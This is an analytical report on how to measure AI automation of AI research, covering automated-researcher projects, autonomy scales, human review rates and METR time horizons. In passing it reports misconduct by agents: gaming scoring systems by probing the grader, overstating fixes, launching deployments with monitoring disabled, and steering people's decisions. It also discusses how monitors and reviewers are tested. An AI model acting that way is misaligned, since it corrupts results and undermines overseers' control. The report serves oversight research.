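The paper was accepted even though its research was flawed. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, so the network may have already seen many of the answers. The paper also misinterpreted one chart and made a claim that another chart contradicted.

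In 2025, AI Scientist-v2 could take a project from a chosen idea to a paper that workshop reviewers would accept. It had not shown that it could also choose among its forty ideas, or produce a result that others could rely on. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026), which presented the work in *Nature* in March 2026, warned that such systems could overburden reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature. That would make acceptance an even weaker endpoint.

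### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In two projects in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators used numerical scores instead of reviewers. In the April weak-to-strong project of Wen and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model (the student) on the answers of a weaker one (the teacher). Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

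The "best possible result" is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible result is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves and shared results on a forum. Anthropic says the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction.

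People had a substantial role in the project. They chose the problem, the scoring method, the models and the data, and gave the agents working versions of earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Agents without one converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. But the researchers didn't impose a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents did better in early trials when they could plan their own work.

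People also had to watch for cheating. Some agents worked out correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to exploit, but hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

The best method the agents discovered also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly and that a better adaptation might work. Still, the agents' project had achieved a high score on small models but had not produced a better production model.

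In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach in August to ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

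For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison favours the agents. They received a score after every attempt and could try again, whereas the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates its result somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents needed hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that their advantage came more from repeated attempts than from better first guesses. This advantage is still useful, since a company can buy repeated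 attempts very cheaply.

The project also tested whether the agents needed human direction within a problem. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, in contrast to the April result. The difference might be because the newer agents were more capable or because they all had the literature survey. But people chose the problem and the score in every run, so neither project tested whether agents could choose these themselves.

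Another experiment came closer to having an AI system help build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct the ten problems in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 could only create data, not devise training methods, and the audit covered only those ten problems. Building a successor also involves far more than correcting its behaviour.

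The table lists what people supplied in each project. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to split up work.

| Project | Problem | Measure of success | Scaffold and limits | Selection of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Workshop theme, then three of about forty AI ideas | Workshop reviewers' scores | Four-stage search and a paper-writing program | People chose the best manuscript for each idea |
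| Weak-to-strong training (April 2026) | The problem and a loose line of attack for each agent | Share of the performance gap recovered | Shared forum and earlier methods, but no fixed workflow | Score, then people chose methods for further tests |
| Ten alignment failures (August 2026) | One failure at a time | Three to five benchmarks and a check on general abilities | Literature survey, AI monitors and about 30 minutes of training per method | Score, then a benchmark the agents had not seen |
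| Early Claude Opus 4.8 (August 2026) | All ten failures together | Automated behavioural audit | Permission to create data only | Highest audit score without serious side effects |

### Research with a ready-made score

One objection to both Anthropic projects is that most research does not come with a score. Wen and colleagues call their problem "outcome-gradable" and acknowledge that most current alignment research is not. Whoever turns a vague worry about deception into five benchmarks has already done much of the thinking, and the remaining work is to search for anything that raises the score. The cheating shows that people are still needed after that, to fix the scoring when agents find a way around it. On this view, the agents carried out the middle of a project very well, but people handled the beginning and kept control of the end.

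Anthropic replies that most progress comes from the middle. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Much of this work does have natural scores, such as how well a model predicts new text or how fast a program runs. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The exact multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was.

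Wen and colleagues add that research judgement may matter less than people think. If good judgement just means choosing directions that work, a company could get the same benefit by trying many directions and keeping the successful ones.

This argument works well when each attempt takes little time and compute. The August agents could test some 150 methods on a problem because each took about half an hour to train. If each test took ten days, 150 tests in a row would take about four years, and running them all at once would require 150 times as many chips. A company in that position has to choose its experiments carefully, a skill that agents don't need when they can test many methods quickly. Quick tests can also mislead, because a gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one, as the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests.

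There is some evidence that the necessary judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the person's 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project.

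Whether a threshold condition should count projects that come with a ready-made score depends on what the condition is meant to detect. If the concern is that AI capabilities will improve too fast, the condition should count these projects, because a company could make a lot of progress on scored problems alone. A condition meant to detect research done without people should be stricter and require the system to work out for itself what to measure.

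Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare safety failures may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only after days of autonomous work. A company could therefore meet an end-to-end definition for capabilities research well before it meets the same definition for safety research.

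## Grades of autonomy and the functions humans keep

Under a replacement or end-to-end definition, an AI system either meets the threshold or doesn't, which loses a lot of information. Anthropic's alignment agents designed every experiment themselves but worked on problems that people had chosen and scored, so neither "autonomous" nor "not autonomous" describes them well. A graded scale can record how far AI has taken over each part of research. It also lets a company apply light measures at low grades and heavier ones at high grades.

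### Epoch AI's scale

Each of the more than sixty tasks on Epoch AI's June 2026 list has an automation level from 0 to 5. Epoch AI assigned the first levels using its own estimate of how much current AI automated each task, an approach it calls quite subjective. The table paraphrases the six levels and uses one task from the list, monitoring a training run, to show how the company that wanted to test sorted text might work at each level.

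| Automation level | Meaning | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer checks the charts every hour and restarts the run if it crashes |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI marks suspicious charts, but the engineer reads all of them and makes every repair |
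| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | An agent traces a crash to a damaged file and writes a fix, and the engineer decides whether to use it |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent told to keep the run healthy finds and repairs faults overnight, and the engineer approves its changes |
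| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent looks after every run, and the engineer reads a monthly summary |

Epoch AI split a task in two wherever AI might take over the parts at very different times. It split tasks that need research judgement into especially small parts, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. One such task is deciding whether to use a promising training recipe at a larger scale.

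The list describes how people do AI research now, which is a weakness if a threshold condition depends on it. Epoch AI points out that agents may never need to write a memo summarizing a project's findings if they can share information another way. The memo task could then stay at level 0 forever without slowing research, and a rule that required every task to reach level 5 would never take effect. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might improve AI by methods that look nothing like today's research, which the list would not cover at all.

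### The comparison with self-driving cars

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, likens these grades to the levels of driving automation, which also run from 0 to 5. Both scales grade how much of the work a person still does, not how well the machine does it. But level 4 means something very different on each scale. A level 4 car drives itself under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city, and nobody in it has to watch the road. At Epoch AI's level 4, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, more like the driver of a level 2 car, who must watch the road throughout. The general scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is closer to the one for cars. At its level 4, an agent does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and people oversee it when those circumstances don't hold.

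A passenger chooses the destination even in a level 5 car. In research, choosing the goal is part of the work, and scales differ on whether AI must do it to reach the top level. On Epoch AI's scale, an agent that monitors training runs unaided gets a 5 for that task even if it has no say in what the company trains. The same agent could get at most a 4 on the five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, because level 5 there also requires a system to identify research objectives. Level 5 in *Defining AI Agents* means doing all tasks without any oversight or control, which would rule out even the engineer's monthly summary. Anyone writing a threshold condition that refers to "level 5 autonomy" therefore has to say which scale they mean.

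The comparison also fails because a research organisation, unlike a car, does dozens of jobs, and each can be at a different level of autonomy. When ZGCM-1's developers graded their own work, operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment reached level 4, but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was typically at level 2 and never above level 3. They concluded that a single grade for the whole workflow would be misleading.

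### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's grades to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well agents are overseen, and how companies allocate computing power. Its automation index measures the first of these.

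To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. IT之家 reports that Claude then investigated how these tasks were done and how much AI contributed, and that a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

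Anthropic found that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. So at least 64% of the work was at exactly level 3, where people direct the AI closely and make the decisions. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the 26% as work that AI completed "with only high-level supervision", but at level 4 people also correct the AI's course and approve its output.

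The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could have come from a small change. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, slightly better agents, or staff who had learned to trust them slightly more, could have moved many of those tasks into level 4 at once.

The index measures use rather than capability, so it would fall if managers took work back from the agents. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down. The same agent might be at level 2 in a cautious company and at level 4 in a company that trusts agents more. The 79% success rate that Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents on training-run checks is closer to a measure of capability.

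### When Claude grades Claude

Claude could only grade work that was recorded. If an engineer decides over lunch to change the direction of an experiment and then types one line to the agent, the records will make Claude look more independent than it was. The records can also understate Claude's contribution, because a researcher may get an idea from Claude and write it up without crediting it.

Using a separate model as the grader doesn't remove errors that both models tend to make. If an agent writes that it has "fixed and verified" a bug that somebody else had to repair, a grader with the same training may well accept the claim. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the same concern about AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

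It is also unclear which way the company's interests would bias the result. A high figure helps market Claude, but it also suggests that Anthropic is approaching a dangerous threshold. Anthropic could reasonably check the result by having staff grade a few hundred of the tasks they worked on, without seeing Claude's grades, and publishing how often the two agreed.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, but the public may learn little from such access. METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI could not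 yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. That supports the index's finding of no level 5 work, but it can't be used to check the 26% figure for level 4.

### What a percentage of work can conceal

The share of the work that AI leads depends on how the work is counted. Suppose the sorted-text company has ten kinds of task, which would take its staff 1,000 hours a week without AI. AI now leads four of them: writing experiment code (300 hours), monitoring runs (250), cleaning data (150) and making charts (100). People lead the other six, which account for the remaining 200 hours and include choosing ideas, interpreting results and deciding what goes into the main model. AI therefore leads 40% of the kinds of task but 80% of the hours.

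The count of tasks depends on how the list's author divides the work. If the author splits "monitoring runs" into four smaller tasks, AI leads seven of thirteen tasks, or 54%, although nobody is working any differently.

Measuring by hours causes a different problem, because agents and people work at different speeds. The 80% figure uses the time that people would have needed. If the agents finish their 800 hours of work in 80, and the company counts the hours actually spent, AI's share drops to 80 out of 280, or 29%. Running many agents at once raises AI's share. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Agents therefore accounted for about six-sevenths of those hours across the company, but Claude led only 26% of the company's AI R&D work that month.

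If the worry is speed, the hours that people would have needed are probably the best unit, since by Amdahl's law the remaining human hours limit the speedup. No percentage is an adequate measure of human control, because the six tasks that people kept take only a fifth of the hours but include all the most important decisions.

Averaging the grades themselves is worse, because the numbers rank the levels but don't measure equal steps. A company with half its tasks at level 1 and half at level 5 would average 3, or "collaborates", even though AI and people don't collaborate on any of its tasks.

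An average can also hide a line of research that AI leads from start to finish. Suppose a company has twenty lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads two tasks in every line, or 20% of the total. If AI then takes the lead on the other eight tasks in one line, which looks for ways to make training more efficient, the company's figure rises only to 24%. It would rise by the same amount if AI instead gained one task in each of eight lines, with people still leading most of the work everywhere. But only the first change gives the company a project that AI leads from question to result while people merely supervise, and that project improves the training of the next model.

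Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a grade for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. This is a sensible addition to Anthropic's index. The finding that Claude was not fully autonomous anywhere doesn't rule out such a line, because every task in it could be at level 4.

### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research from people to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They divide decisions into direction-setting (choosing the research questions and experiments) and authorization (approving steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if wrong).

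At the sorted-text company, doing the work means writing the sorting code and running the small models. Reviewing includes checking that the code hasn't dropped any documents and that the agents haven't cheated. Setting the direction means choosing sorted text from forty ideas, and authorizing the result means allowing the method into the main training run. Releasing a model and loosening the controls on agents are also authorization decisions.

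Pistillo and colleagues believe that the leading companies have almost finished handing off the work itself. They note that 90% of Anthropic's R&D work is at level 3 or above, and that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts. Their conclusion seems too strong, since most of that R&D work is at level 3, where people still direct it closely. They are more convincing when they add that the remaining human steps account for more of the delay as everything else gets faster. They quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person's input, which gives the company an obvious reason to remove the person.

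People review a very small share of what agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. This implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. Another system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI reached a human reviewer.

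These numbers cover only the safety monitoring. Engineers also read agents' code during ordinary work, but they can't read everything. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their own agents' output. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

Reading a tiny share of transcripts could be enough if a good filter sends people the few that matter. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted flaws, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

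People have kept most control over decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest in their summary that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing off important decisions about safety and deployment. That doesn't follow, because at level 4 a person still approves the output. Epoch AI's list also leaves out safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues note this in a footnote, and elsewhere they accept that people still set the broad directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The rise is better evidence that people make fewer of the small decisions on the way to a goal they have set.

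A company could hand off direction-setting and authorization to agents in either order. If agents chose every research question but a person approved every large training run, people could stop a project but might not understand why the research was heading that way, and could choose only among the options the agents proposed. If people chose the questions but agents approved their own large runs, people would know the goal but might find out too late what the agents had launched to reach it. A condition that refers only to "human decision-making" would not distinguish between these two companies.

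### Ability and authority

Pistillo and colleagues count handoff as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without people. An agent that would choose well among the forty ideas has the capability to decide, and it has the authority if it may spend the company's computing power on its choice without asking anyone. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, also separates capability from authority. Showing that a system can do a job doesn't give it permission to do that job, and an organisation may authorize less than its technology could support. The framework rates the independence an organisation has authorized on a separate scale, which it distinguishes from a capability score.

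An agent's ability is hard to test because it requires finding out whether the rejected ideas would have worked better. Its authority is easier to check, since much of it is recorded in the company's access settings. An auditor could look up how many chips an agent can assign to an experiment without approval, and whether it can change training runs or the tests used to evaluate the next model. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose this information, along with a list of decisions reserved for people. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which.

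However, agents don't always stay within their formal permissions. Some of OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Companies would therefore also have to report any time an agent made a decision they had reserved for people.

A threshold condition based only on ability would miss a mediocre agent with permission to start large training runs, which may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only make suggestions. If the condition were based only on authority, a company could avoid meeting it indefinitely by requiring a human signature.

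*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND, identifies a research agent's "autonomy level" as one determinant of how much oversight it requires. Pistillo and colleagues say this corresponds to Epoch AI's 0 to 5 levels. Because autonomy is only one determinant, two agents at the same level may need very different oversight. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips can affect how efficiently models run, while one that designs new architectures and works on the alignment of future models could affect those models' goals and how the company tests them. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore track the automation level together with the computing power and access that an agent can use without approval.

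### Whether approval counts as involvement

Because people cannot approve everything agents do, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible each action is. It distinguishes a person "in the loop", whose approval the agent must wait for, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in. Either could count as supervision under Epoch AI's level 4.

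A human on the loop is useful only if they can act in time. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Someone in the loop can be just as ineffective. An employee who spends a 40-hour week reviewing 480 proposals has five minutes for each, but only 30 seconds if the number grows tenfold. The reviewer may also depend on the agent for the facts. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Aghion and Tirole on the difference between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision). People with formal authority tend to approve what their better-informed subordinates propose. In a recent trial by Anthropic researchers, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and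 people chose that option 86% of the time. Some may have thought hard and found the agent's arguments convincing, but the agent still largely determined the result.

The best test of an approver is whether they reject bad proposals more often than good ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones approvers reject. The company should also count how many sound proposals they reject. Suppose two managers each reject 5% of sound proposals. One rejects 16 of 20 flawed proposals and is clearly exercising judgement. The other rejects one of the 20, which is also 5%, so that manager's approval is no evidence that a proposal is good. Approvers may perform somewhat worse in practice than on the test, because people are more careful when they suspect they are being tested.

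Whether the second manager counts as involved depends on what the threshold condition is for. If it is about speed, the manager counts to some extent, because the agents have to wait for a signature and the company can stop the process by withholding it. If it is about human control, the manager shouldn't count. A company that finds its approvers can't tell good proposals from bad ones should report the decisions they approve as made by AI.

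## Intervention frequency, unsupervised duration and reliability

Epoch AI's grades depend on somebody's judgement of who led a task, but other measures of autonomy rely on counting. Intervention frequency is the number of interventions per run or per hour of work. An intervention is a human act during a run that corrects, redirects, unblocks or stops an AI system. Unsupervised duration is how long a system works between human acts. Reliability is the share of attempts at a given kind of task that end in a correct result. These measures often improve together as models get better, but a system can do very well on one and badly on another.

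Suppose the sorted-text company asks an agent to compare its two small models. In the first hour, the agent mistakenly gives both models the same text in the same order. It then trains, measures and writes for 72 hours without supervision or intervention, and the result is worthless. Another agent makes six mistakes a day, but a researcher corrects each one, and nine in ten of its comparisons are sound. If the company counted only successes, the second agent would look far more autonomous than it is. OpenAI's figures on its agents' successful tasks include many runs that people rescued in this way.

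Real systems can also run for a long time without being reliable. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 reportedly worked on one job for over seven hours, but METR estimated that it would succeed only half the time on tasks that take a person 80 minutes.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability. This length is the system's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR has applied it since.

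METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR treats it as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

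METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and launches six independent runs of each task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and change those scores if necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

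p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* = 1/2 when *t* = *h*. The parameter β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may never run for two hours. A system with a 50% horizon may also succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

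### Why long tasks strain the method

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its abilities (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizons were much shorter. *My picture of the present in AI*, written after the 50% figures had become unreliable, put them at a bit over an hour for the best public models.

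The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but that requires timing people on them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to try one. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the extended measure relies less on the timing that made the original attractive.

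Horizon estimates are very uncertain even for shorter tasks. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and suggested that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range that determined the headline figures at the time. Most were cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which companies train their models to solve anyway. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same.

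Human completion times are another source of error. METR uses only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they would if it also counted people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

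Equal ratios of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

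These figures may not apply to AI research. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. METR's November update included some open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal called the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

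Faisal also describes calculations that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours respectively. The gap probably reflects differences in how the companies define and score tasks, as well as in task difficulty, but it is too large to ignore. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on its researchers' tasks than on METR's original ones.

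### From 50% to 99%

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed far more than half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since a model can't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. Even in a simple test, a company would have to see 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, compared with 14 in a row for 80% reliability.

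The alternative is to calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *h* of task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

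p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The horizon for any success rate *p* is therefore *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). If an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours, its horizon is 16 × 0.322, or about 5 hours, at 80% and 16 × 0.0145 hours, or about 14 minutes, at 99%.

The 80% horizon may be even shorter in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with about three times in Ord's formula. The table shows what each of these ratios implies for a 16-hour horizon, assuming METR's type of curve.

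| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, 80% horizon four times shorter | METR's curve, 80% horizon six times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 51 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The three columns differ by less than a factor of two at 80% reliability, but by more than a factor of five at 99%. When a threshold condition requires 99% reliability and is calculated from a 50% horizon, the result depends mostly on the choice of curve.

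Ord's formula can be applied to a research project whose stages must all succeed. If the project has twenty stages and the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the project 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete it 80% of the time, the agent would need about a 98.9% chance at each stage. This assumes that stages fail independently, that all are equally risky, and that nobody, including the agent, corrects errors.

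METR's results make it difficult to tell whether agents fail at a constant rate. In 2026 Ord concluded that they probably don't, because success falls more slowly on long tasks than his formula predicts, as it would if agents became less likely to fail the longer they worked. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Doubling the length barely lowers its success rate because by ten hours it has already failed at almost all of the hard tasks, and the successes come from the easy ones.

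Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations, because an agent that always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others is facing a mixture of tasks it can and can't do. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the failure rate drops as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results were hard to reconcile with a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer data, the result depended on whether task lengths came from timing people or from experts' guesses. Zhao also stresses that METR's data cannot settle the question, because they never include the same task at more than one length. Controlled experiments that vary a task's length address it more directly. On METR's evidence alone, a company shouldn't assume that an agent that has worked safely for one day has become less likely to fail on the second.

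### Repairing errors and trying again

The twenty-stage project is much more likely to succeed if errors are caught. If the agent checks its own work and repairs half of its failed stages, each stage succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole project 60% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, the project succeeds 90% of the time. Repairing errors could matter more than making fewer of them, and people may be good at it. Ord found that people's success on METR's tasks fell more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%. They may have been better at correcting their earlier mistakes, although mixing stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

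The arithmetic is the same if a researcher makes the repairs. An agent that fails 5% of its stages, with a researcher who catches nine failures in ten, also completes 90% of its projects and needs a little under one intervention per project. This agent has the same success rate as one that repairs its own mistakes, but a condition about research without people is meant to distinguish the two.

An agent can also make several attempts, but attempts at the same task are far from independent. If they were independent, an agent with a 36% chance of completing the twenty-stage project in one attempt would have an 89% chance of completing it at least once in five. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in METR's data all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-5 would gain nothing from another attempt at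 the third of tasks it always solves, and probably little on the third it always fails. Endless retries might raise its success across all the tasks from about half to about two-thirds.

That consistency is useful when a company needs the agent to succeed every time. In an analysis that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for succeeding in a single attempt was only about 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding in all four of four attempts. If the failure rate had been constant and the same for every task, it would have been four times as long.

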